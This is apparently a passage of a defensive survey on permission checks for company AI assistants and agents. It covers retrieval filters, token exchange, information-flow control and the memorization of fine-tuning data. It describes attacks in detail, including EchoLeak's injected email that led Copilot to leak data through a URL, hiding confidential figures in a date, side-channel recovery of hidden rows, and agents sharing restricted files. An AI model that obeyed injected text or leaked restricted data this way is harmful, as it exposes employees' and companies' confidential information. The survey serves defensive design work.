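All of these designs need a label on every document. A company could avoid the labelling by having a language model judge from a description of the user's role whether to answer. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with rules from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each spell belongs to certain types of character. For example, the system was supposed to refuse to answer a wizard who asked about a healing spell. It was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

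On a combined measure of wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked questions, where 1 is perfect, the learned filter scored 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model. A static filter that compared the user's role with each spell's labels scored 0.93 to 0.94. Judging by the best model's recall, the learned filter failed to block about 9% of the forbidden questions and the static one about 2%. The models were small even for 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But the test also understates how well the static filter would work on company documents, because some of its failures occurred when the model answered from what it had learned about the game in training. A model could not reveal a Norwell engineer's salary that way unless someone had trained it on company data.

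The accuracy of learned filters also depends on how people phrase their questions. Liu and colleagues cite a filter for confidential company projects that caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when questions left out the project's name. Employees often write "the acquisition" instead of the name and assume the assistant will know which one they mean.

### What can still leak after filtering

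Some systems search for similar passages and also follow links in a graph of people, companies and projects to collect background. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this creates a leak that plain vector search doesn't have. For example, the clerk's question about Aldous Valve might bring up a delivery schedule that the clerk is allowed to read. The schedule mentions the supplier, the supplier's entry in the graph links to the planned acquisition, and the system adds the board's draft to the model's input. A filter on the original search results doesn't cover the draft, so the system has to check permissions again at every link. Those checks still rely on the labels, and according to Liu and colleagues, defences for this kind of system remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong. Attackers can also follow links on purpose, and *A Survey of Secure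 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks that recover parts of such graphs over many queries.

Shared caches are another way around the filter. To save time and money, a system may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks a similar question. If a payroll officer asks what the design engineer earns and the clerk later asks the same thing, the clerk may get the stored answer without a search. Arceo and Narsing name saved conversations and stored tool results as places where data can leak between tenants. Giving each employee a separate cache prevents leaks between employees but saves much less. Norwell could instead store each answer with a list of the documents used to write it, and reuse the answer only for people who may currently read all of them. Anyone in the company could then get a stored answer about travel rules, but only the payroll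 office could get one about a salary.

Counts and lists of names can give away restricted facts, just as the refusal that named the Aldous Valve file did. A message such as "14 documents found, 11 available to you" reveals that three restricted documents exist. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) points to a similar problem when an assistant answering a question about a database asks which of several people or companies the user means. If the clerk asks about a payment to Keller and the assistant offers "Keller, supplier" and "Keller, severance agreement", the choices themselves reveal that someone named Keller has a severance agreement. The system therefore has to check permissions before it shows the candidates, as well as before it fetches their records.

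It is safest to give the same response whether a document doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it. But someone who should have access then can't tell that a wrong permission is to blame, so false denials are harder to find. Norwell could give identical responses for deals and personnel matters, but tell people when a project file is restricted so that they can ask for access.

Database filters can leak hidden data even when they return only permitted results. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied row-level security in PostgreSQL and document-level security in two text search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. For speed, these systems may run a query over all the data and then remove forbidden results. In PostgreSQL, the query can take slightly longer if it matched hidden rows. In the text search systems, the relevance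 scores of permitted documents depend partly on the words in hidden ones. Earlier researchers had used such effects to test whether a particular value was present. Espiritu and Cash reconstructed whole hidden records and approximate text by sending many chosen queries. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the attacks rest on measurements that others can repeat.

An ordinary question to Norwell's assistant won't trigger this kind of leak, because the attacker needs some control over the queries. An assistant that translates questions into database queries may give users that control, particularly if it also displays scores or response times. Norwell can restrict the kinds of query the assistant writes, hide the scores and cap the number of queries per person. Keeping pay data in a separate database removes the problem for everyone without access to that database,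 because their queries never run over the hidden rows.

None of these filters stops a user from inferring restricted information from permitted documents, such as the two budget files. Norwell could keep the two files out of the same answer, but the clerk could ask for the totals one at a time and subtract. Indexing totals for whole departments instead of small teams would be more effective, though managers who legitimately need the team figures would then have to open the original files.

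## Checking permissions when agents use tools or serve several people

A retrieval filter is enough when one employee searches the company's documents and only that employee sees the answer. Agents also query live databases, send email and write to data stores that other people can read, so every tool call needs its own permission check. That check has to cover the people who will receive the result as well as the person who asked.

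### Whose permissions the agent uses

Norwell's assistant signs in to the personnel database with its own account, so nothing in its queries identifies the person asking. The database therefore returns a design engineer's salary even when the purchasing clerk asked for it. Arceo and Narsing count this among the basic gaps in today's agents.

If the query includes the clerk's identity, the database can apply the clerk's permissions and return only the clerk's own salary. The model may still misread a request or follow an injected instruction, but it can't obtain more than the clerk could. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can trigger any action the agent could take at a user's request. By that standard, if the agent uses an account that can read 20,000 salaries, every question puts all of them at risk.

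Norwell could simply hand the agent the clerk's own sign-in, but an agent that looks up invoices would then also be able to read the clerk's mail and appraisals. It is safer to exchange the sign-in for a narrower token, a signed digital statement of who may do what. An internet standard from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, defines a format for this. At Norwell the exchange might work as follows:

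1. The clerk signs in, and the company's identity service issues a token that names the clerk and works only with the assistant.
2. The clerk asks a question, and the model requests a lookup in the personnel database.
3. Ordinary software around the model sends the clerk's token and the assistant's own credential to the identity service, and asks for read access to that database.
4. The identity service checks both and confirms that the assistant may act for employees there. It then issues a new token that names the clerk as the person served and the assistant as the program acting. This token allows only reading, only in the personnel database, and only for five minutes.
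5. The database verifies the new token, applies the clerk's permissions, returns what they allow, and logs both names.

The model never handles a token, so injected text can't make it reveal or alter one. The software that handles tokens should run on the company's servers. Arceo and Narsing warn that if it runs on the user's computer, the user can change it to skip the checks, though they acknowledge that running it on a server slows some tool calls.

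Short-lived tokens also reduce the delay before a withdrawn permission takes effect. If the database trusts the list of groups in a token until the token expires, the average delay is half the token's lifetime. At Norwell's rate of withdrawals and questions, one-hour tokens would cause about 25 leaks a year and five-minute tokens about 2.

Some older systems accept only a single service account. Norwell would have to put a small program in front of each of these systems to check the employee's permissions before passing the query on.

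### Long-running agents, sub-agents and scheduled jobs

The token exchange works best when a person has just signed in and is waiting for an answer. Suppose instead that on Monday a personnel analyst asks an agent to compare pay across five countries, a task that takes three days. The agent needs a longer-lived credential to obtain new tokens while the analyst is away, and anyone who steals it can use it for three days too. If the analyst moves to another department on Tuesday, the identity service can refuse the next token, but the salaries the agent collected on Monday are still in its notes. Arceo and Narsing describe the same gap in long conversations, where systems keep earlier material without checking at each turn whether the user is still allowed to see it. Norwell's agent should record the source of everything it keeps and check the permissions again before using it.

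Agents can also delegate work to other agents. If the pay agent passes its own token to a sub-agent that only converts currencies, the sub-agent can read salaries as well. Each hand-over should therefore include another token exchange that narrows the rights. The 2020 standard lets a token list the agents that handled the request earlier, but only for information, not for access decisions. A company that wants to refuse requests that have passed through a supplier's agent has to add that rule itself.

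Nobody is signed in when a scheduled job runs. Suppose a manager sets up a weekly report on the team's sick leave, then changes departments. If the job runs with the manager's rights, it will fail once Norwell withdraws those rights, or keep sending out health data if Norwell forgets to. A general service account would keep the report running but could read everything. A reasonable compromise is a separate account for each job, limited to the records the job needs, with an owner who has to renew it every few months. The job must also check its recipients each time it runs, because mailing list membership changes.

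### Checking everyone who takes part

Limiting the assistant to Alice's permissions would not have stopped Bob from receiving Project X's revenue, disguised as a date in her reply. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone involved before any retrieved content enters the model's input. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use only what both of them are allowed to read. If Bob copied in Charlie, all three must have access. In a shared document, the assistant may use only what everyone who can open the document is allowed to read. The rule doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it also prevents accidents in which Alice's assistant adds a restricted figure to a reply because it seems relevant.

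The rule makes the assistant less useful. When Norwell's clerk writes to an engineer, the assistant can use only the 400,000 passages open to everybody, not the purchasing department's 240,000, which deal with the clerk's work. When the clerk writes to a supplier, it can use almost only published material.

Yet telling a supplier when to deliver is part of the clerk's job, even if the supplier may not open the schedule that contains the date. Access control lists record who may open a file, not which facts from it an employee may pass on. Norwell could recover some of this usefulness by keeping the facts it routinely shares with each supplier in a separate document that the assistant may use in messages to that supplier.

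Bhatt and colleagues also allow for consent. If Alice reviews the assistant's drafts, it can ask her permission to use something Bob may not read. If it sends messages without review, it must leave such material out. If the assistant shows Alice only a draft that proposes 7 May, she will probably approve it, but she would be suspicious if it asked, "Use the Project X revenue report in a reply to Bob?"

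Even clear questions work less well if they come too often. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who get frequent prompts start approving them without thinking. Alice may also lack the authority to consent, since being allowed to read a report doesn't mean she may release it. For pay, health and deal data, Norwell should ask the data's owner instead.

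### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider obtain internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search added that email to the model's input along with internal files. The model followed instructions in the email, and its answer included a web address that contained internal data. The employee's software loaded the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, but it missed these.

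The file permissions worked, because the employee was entitled to read everything Copilot retrieved. But the system failed to keep outside text separate from internal data, so a stranger's email could direct what the model did with company files. It also failed to isolate the answer, so merely displaying it could contact an outside server.

The participant rule would have prevented this if it had counted the email's sender as a participant. But Norwell's employees get mail from outsiders all day, and if every outside email in the model's input ruled out internal files, the assistant could answer few questions about anyone's mailbox. A more practical design tracks where text came from separately from who may receive it.

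### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Anything the model writes inherits the strictest labels of its inputs. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read it:

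readers of the output = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2 ∩ …

Before a tool sends anything, ordinary code checks that every recipient is in that set.

Suppose Norwell's purchasing manager is on the team planning to buy Aldous Valve. The manager asks an agent to email the supplier's sales contact about a late delivery.

| Step | Who may read the new material | Who may read the output |
|---|---|---|
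| The agent opens the delivery schedule | Manager, clerk, sales contact | Manager, clerk, sales contact |
| The agent searches for "Aldous Valve" and gets the board's draft | Manager, finance director | Manager |
| The agent writes the email | No new material | Manager |
| The agent tries to send the email to the sales contact | No new material | Manager, so the code refuses |

The code blocks the email even if it mentions only the delivery. This is a false denial, but the code can't detect whether the draft influenced the wording. For the same reason, it would also block an email that hid the purchase price in a harmless-looking date.

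The permission check must account for what a tool is about to read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check that considers only what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the ledger hasn't entered the model's input yet. *APPA* therefore works out the label the call would produce and checks the recipients against it.

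### CaMeL and FIDES

A single email from outside would make everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, some systems keep outside text away from the model that decides what to do. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools processes the retrieved material. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't change in response to what the tools return.

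FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. The planner can also ask an isolated model a narrow question about a variable, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker almost no room to insert instructions. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but FIDES then restricts what the planner may do.

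Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks with prompt injections. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when not under attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
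|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's stronger o1 raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables. Current models would probably do better still. FIDES fails other tasks by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the payment because an attacker could have written the file.

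Resisting attacks is only limited evidence that a system keeps information confidential. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a newer system, ELBA, on 105 AgentDojo attacks, and both resisted all of them even without enforcing any policy. Keeping outside text away from the planner was enough to stop them, so the attacks did not test the policies on who may receive which information. Most of Norwell's leaks would come from innocent requests rather than attacks.

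In the version of the policy that Kolluri and colleagues describe, an agent may send data if the recipients are cleared to read it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The second condition lets Alice deliberately send a report to somebody who isn't on its access list, but it also lets the agent leak the report if she chooses the wrong recipient. Norwell should let agents send pay, health and deal data only to cleared recipients.

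Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL would not stop Bob's attack, because a normal plan for answering an email already includes searching the mailbox and writing a reply, so Bob doesn't need to change the plan. They add that covert encoding can get around CaMeL's policies. This objection is strong against any policy that examines the wording of a message, but weaker against a strict list of readers, because a reply based on the revenue report would inherit the report's list, and Bob is not on it.

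Costa and colleagues acknowledge, however, that FIDES's labels track data passed directly from one step to another, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If Norwell's agent books a meeting with Aldous Valve only after the board approves the purchase, the invitation reveals the decision. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would block too much ordinary work.

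Microsoft made FIDES available to other developers in May 2026 by adding it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as an experimental feature.

### When labels restrict too much

As an agent reads more documents, the set of people who may receive its output can only shrink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. Norwell's purchasing manager would face this problem on the first day, because an agent that had opened the board's draft could no longer write to any supplier.

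Dividing work among several agents somewhat limits the spread of sensitivity labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents, without language models, on tasks of 20 tool calls and counted how many calls the sensitive label affected. When 4 of the 20 calls returned sensitive data, the share of affected calls was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages went through a central agent than if agents contacted each other directly. Labels spread less with more agents, but 20 agents in direct contact have 190 connections to monitor, compared with 10 for 5 agents.

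Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. Norwell, for example, could let one agent handle the acquisition and another write to suppliers. But Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents fully solves the problem, so companies still need a safe way to loosen labels.

One way to remove unnecessary labels is to keep only those of inputs that influenced the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence. It removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. It kept the labels on almost all the inputs that carried attacks, and no attack got past the policy check in the test. But the estimate can be wrong, so this method reintroduces a probabilistic check, and avoiding such checks was the system's main advantage.

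*APPA* keeps the labels strict and offers ways around a refusal. A person or a fixed rule can approve one exact message to one exact recipient, without loosening anything for later messages. The system can also start a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the risky material and returns only a value from a fixed list. In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That many runs can only rule out success rates above roughly 1 in 440, which is far higher than Norwell's 4 in a million.

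If people have to approve exceptions, the agent should need as few approvals as possible. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the rules that apply so that it can account for them in its plan. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so an agent working through ten requests in an email needs one approval instead of ten.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed without human approval |
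|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

All four used OpenAI's o3-mini, and only their ranking is likely to hold for newer models. Prudentia requires users to approve each message that would release confidential data, rather than approve such releases in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

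A second model can take over some of these decisions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data. Code checks where the data came from and where it is going. If necessary, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records, without seeing the conversation in which an attacker may have misled the agent. Under eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items. A defense that relied on detailed instructions to the agent leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of sensitive items under three of those attacks. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with the best of the other defenses.

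### Restrictions the agent cannot see

Labels protect data only if somebody has applied them correctly and they reach the code that makes the access decision. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that the engineer may not see. The personnel department has put it there temporarily. The restriction appears in neither the file's title nor the tool's response, so the agent shares all three files.

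Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, tested five models on 60 requests of this kind. Each model broke the policy on 54 to 59 of them. The instructions told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made the results worse. But even a careful agent could not have looked up which file was restricted, because no tool showed it. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, by contrast, the agent could look up the deciding fact.

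Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% across all models. With the rules added, one model still broke the policy in 85% of cases and another in 25%. A filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures caught only 40% of the violations.

Wu and Gong also built Sentinel, ordinary code that stores each document's restrictions and each recipient's role. Before the agent shares or sends anything, Sentinel checks who would receive what against the rules. It caught 267 of 304 violations, or 88%, and wrongly blocked 5 permitted actions. The conditions were favourable because every restriction was on record. In 24 of the 37 violations it missed, the rules did not fully cover the situation.

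At Norwell, the tool that shares folders should check whether the recipient is allowed to see each file, and hold back any file whose restrictions are unknown. Checking only that the requester has permission to use the tool is not enough, because that person may well be allowed to share files in general.

### Shared memory and messages between agents

Agents often keep notes between tasks, and several people's agents may share the same notes. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests how private information spreads in such systems. In each of its 265 scenarios, a team has a task such as scheduling an event or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Every fact has two labels, for whether the task requires it and who may know it. The agents can complete every task without disclosing anything improperly.

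The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with strong privacy instructions and no memory.

| Design | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole team | 40.3% | Not comparable | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| One agent per person, messages through a coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
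| One agent per person, direct messages | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

The study automatically scores a single agent as exposing every hidden fact, since all users share it, so that figure doesn't measure the model's behavior. The other violation rates count a fact if the agents disclosed it in any of three runs, so they are higher than single-run rates. Separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less information of every kind, including what the task required.

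Gupta and colleagues then gave the separate agents memory, with a private store for each agent and a store they all shared. In this test, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. They also sent fewer messages, with fewer inappropriate facts in them. But the overall share of hidden facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. The agents were writing these facts into memory that other people's agents could read, so monitoring only the messages would have wrongly suggested that memory improved privacy.

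Like a premature read, a fact in the wrong agent's memory becomes a leak only when it reaches a person, perhaps weeks later in an answer to a question. Small risks add up quickly over a series of tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary agents handled 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks without a privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences of about six tasks.

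In *PiSAs*, a single agent disclosed 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task required, but only 0.2% of facts that had nothing to do with the task. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. If one list of permitted readers covers the whole calendar entry, the colleague can see either both facts or neither. Norwell could store the time and the reason as separate fields with separate permissions.

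Mail and notes have no separate fields, so a model has to judge which details in them to leave out. Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow has a model consider who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This raised the share of completed sequences without a detected privacy failure by 22 to 55 percentage points. Letting it ask the user when in doubt increased the number of permitted tasks it completed, but the user had to do some of the work.

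An agent's memory should go through the same permission checks as documents. Norwell can give each employee's agent a private store by default, and let an agent save a note to a team's store only if everyone on the team may read all of the note's sources. Each note should link to its sources, so that when an employee loses access to a document, their agent also loses access to the notes it took from that document.

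## Models trained on restricted data

Permission checks on retrieval and tools work because restricted text has to pass them before it reaches the model. A model fine-tuned on that text already holds it in parameters shared across thousands of training documents. Those parameters have no access control list, and the model answers without opening a file, so no check runs. If Norwell fine-tunes a model on the personnel department's offer letters, the purchasing clerk can ask it about pay, and the permission system will have no record of the question.

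### How much a fine-tuned model gives away

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorization. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these are averages for particular models and test methods. A tester has to rule out answers that the model could have produced without training on the text. For example, an answer that a Norwell engineer earns about $84,000 may only reflect what engineers usually earn. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends checking for this by running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data.

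In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how the extraction of personal data from a model depends on how often the data appears in its fine-tuning set. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times, to the fine-tuning data of four small models. They gave each model the words that came just before an address or number and checked whether it supplied the rest.

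| Model | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

An engineer's salary at Norwell might appear about ten times, in an offer letter, two appraisals, three budget sheets and a few emails. Deleting duplicate files would not help much, because these are different documents that contain the same fact. Information that appears only once can leak too. Noor and colleagues trained each model with settings chosen to suit its ordinary tasks, and extracted between 0.3% and 29.8% of the values that appeared once.

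The models had only one to two billion parameters, and Bhatt and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models memorized more. However, part of the fine-tuning taught the models to output personal details, which may have made extraction easier.

All four models were fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of d × k parameters, LoRA trains two thin tables, d × r and r × k, and adds their product to the original. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 parameters for that table, 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million.

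Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA almost eliminated memorization. When every training text appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector classed more than half of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model's output as a close paraphrase of training text, but almost none of the output with LoRA. Noor and colleagues probably got a different result because they gave the model the words that led up to the secret, whereas Wang and Li let it write about anything. A clerk who has received a Norwell offer letter could prompt a model the same way Noor and colleagues did, by typing the letter's standard wording with a colleague's name, up to the point where the salary belongs.

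The problem is larger than the table suggests, because the test counted only exact addresses and numbers, not paraphrases. A model trained on the board's papers might paraphrase them by writing that Aldous Valve "will probably belong to Norwell by spring".

### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorized to read every document in its fine-tuning data. It has the same form as the rule for labels on an agent's output:

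users of the model = readers of document 1 ∩ readers of document 2 ∩ …

Anyone who passes this check could have read every document the model was trained on anyway, so it doesn't matter what the model memorized or how they phrase a question. The check is deterministic and runs before the person can use the model. Under the participant rule, everyone who will receive the answer must also pass. For example, when Alice writes to someone outside the company, her assistant must switch to a public model that wasn't trained on company data.

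Like other checks on documents, the rule doesn't correct wrong permissions or prevent inferences from permitted documents, such as Norwell's two budget files.

### Choosing documents and users together

The rule forces a company to choose between training on more documents and serving more people. Bhatt and colleagues represent access permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, users on the other, and a line from each document to every user who may read it. A model trained on a set of documents is safe for a set of users if every one of those users is connected to every one of those documents, a structure called a biclique.

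Suppose Norwell has four documents and three users:

| Document | Clerk | Plant manager | Payroll officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery schedule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay scales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offer letters | No | Yes | Yes |

Four groups are as large as they can be, meaning that Norwell can't add a user or a document to any of them without breaking the rule.

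| Users served | Documents in training | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Handbook | 3 |
| Clerk, plant manager | Handbook, delivery schedule | 4 |
| Plant manager, payroll officer | Handbook, pay scales, offer letters | 6 |
| Plant manager | All four | 4 |

If a model may be used only by people who can read all of its training documents, adding documents can reduce the number of people who may use it. A model for all employees can be trained only on documents that everyone may read, such as the handbook. Training on every document may leave only one permitted user. A compromise is to choose the group of users and shared documents that includes the most individual permissions to read a document, but a clerk who lacks access to some of those documents would then have no company model.

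With millions of documents, finding the group with the most lines can take far too long, since nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own documents, uses a shortcut that Bhatt and colleagues developed:

1. List every distinct access control list in the collection.
2. For each list, gather all the documents that everyone on it may read.
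3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard groups with fewer users or documents than a set minimum.
5. Choose the group with the highest product of users and documents.

Norwell's four documents have three distinct lists, since the pay scales and the offer letters share one. The lists produce groups with products of 3, 4 and 6, so the method picks the group with a product of 6. The plant manager alone is not a candidate group, because no document is open only to the plant manager.

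In other cases the shortcut misses the best group. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ann, Ben and Dev may read another. Starting from either list gives three users and one document, a product of 3. Grouping Ann and Ben with both documents would give a product of 4, but the method does not try that pair of users. Bhatt and colleagues argue that such misses are unlikely in companies where a few lists govern most documents.

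Norwell might have more trouble with the scoring. Its 20,000 employees can all read the same 400,000 passages, so a company-wide model scores 8 billion, the product of the two numbers. If the 40 departments are equal in size, each has 500 people who can read 640,000 passages, so a department's model scores 320 million. The company-wide model scores 25 times higher, although it would learn nothing about any department's work. Norwell could exclude it by setting the minimum at 500,000 passages.

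An administrator can also name the model's intended users. The software then only has to go through the documents once and keep those that all of these users may read. This seems the better option for Norwell, because the administrator knows which department needs a model.

### A separate adapter for each permission group

A company can train a separate adapter for each group instead of choosing one group, with all the adapters sharing the original model. Norwell could have one adapter for the common documents and one for each of its 40 departments. Each adapter would follow the all-documents rule.

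*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this design with documents from 21 websites, which stood in for departments. For each request, a small statistical model ranks the adapters by how well they match the subject. Ordinary code then removes those the user isn't allowed to use, and the system loads the highest-ranked adapter that remains. The ranking can be wrong without causing a leak, because it doesn't decide who may use an adapter.

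The model was given the first half of a document and scored on how well it predicted the second half. The score, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing from at each step, so lower is better.

| Original model | Best-matching adapter | Two best-matching adapters combined | Right adapter forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 588 | 68.0 |
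| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

Predictions were much worse when the user lacked access to the right adapter, as intended. But combining two adapters worsened predictions by a similar amount, and by more for three of the four models. Averaging all the permitted adapters also gave poor results.

Loading only the best-matching adapter can leave out information that a user needs and is allowed to see. For example, a plant manager may have access to both the purchasing and payroll adapters, and needs both to find out how much late deliveries cost in overtime pay. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) filters adapters by permission and, if several remain, merges their responses based on how closely each adapter's documents match the question. It performed at least as well as other leading methods of mixing adapters.

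Norwell could also train an extra adapter on the purchasing and payroll documents together, for people who may read both. There are 780 possible pairs of departments, but Norwell would need adapters only for the combinations that many employees may read.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides data into domains, which are groups of records that require the same credentials, and defines what it means for a model's responses to respect those divisions. Checking that the right adapter was loaded would not show whether the responses depend on it.

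An open-source IBM system checks users' authorization at a gateway before it loads an adapter. Unauthorized users get answers only from the original model, according to *Secure LLM inference* by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues. The paper recommends adapters where document permissions are too coarse, for example when a business partner may know a product's release date but not the full plans. Yet adapter access is coarser than document access, because a user gets either everything the adapter has learned or nothing. Norwell would have to train a separate adapter for partners on a document containing only what they may know.

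### One model that adapts to the user's role

More detailed permissions require more adapters, so some researchers use a single model and try to make it answer differently for each role. Any user's question could then draw out restricted information, and the method has to prevent this every time.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of requests that each role may and may not make. Software put the user's role before each request. Some models only decided whether to allow the request, while others wrote an answer or refusal. In simulated organizations with 20 roles, the first kind allowed 20% to 34% of forbidden requests, and the second allowed 24% to 50%. The models almost always refused people from outside the organization, but often accepted a garbled role such as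 "1..2" in place of "1.2", which ordinary code would reject.

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead intervene while the model is processing text. Each of the model's layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers found that the same question produces noticeably different activations under different permissions. For each department, they average the activations from a set of sample questions to get an anchor, a typical pattern for that department.

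When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software shifts the activations h towards the permitted anchor c and away from the forbidden anchors cⱼ:

new h = h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h)

The values α = 0.6 and β = 0.02 worked best. The method requires no training, so a company can add a department by computing another anchor.

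*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower change to a model's activations. It found that permissions affect activations mostly along a few directions. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. The method learns these directions and a small correction for each permission level, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

| Method | Violations in ordinary tests | Success of false claims about the user's role |
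|---|---|---|
| Role-aware fine-tuning | 20% to 50% of forbidden requests allowed | 30%, or 13% after training on such claims |
| Activation anchors | 0.5% to 0.9%, counting restricted terms in answers | 8.4% to 10.1% |
| Permit, main version | 0.0% on one model, 2.5% on another | 1.0% |

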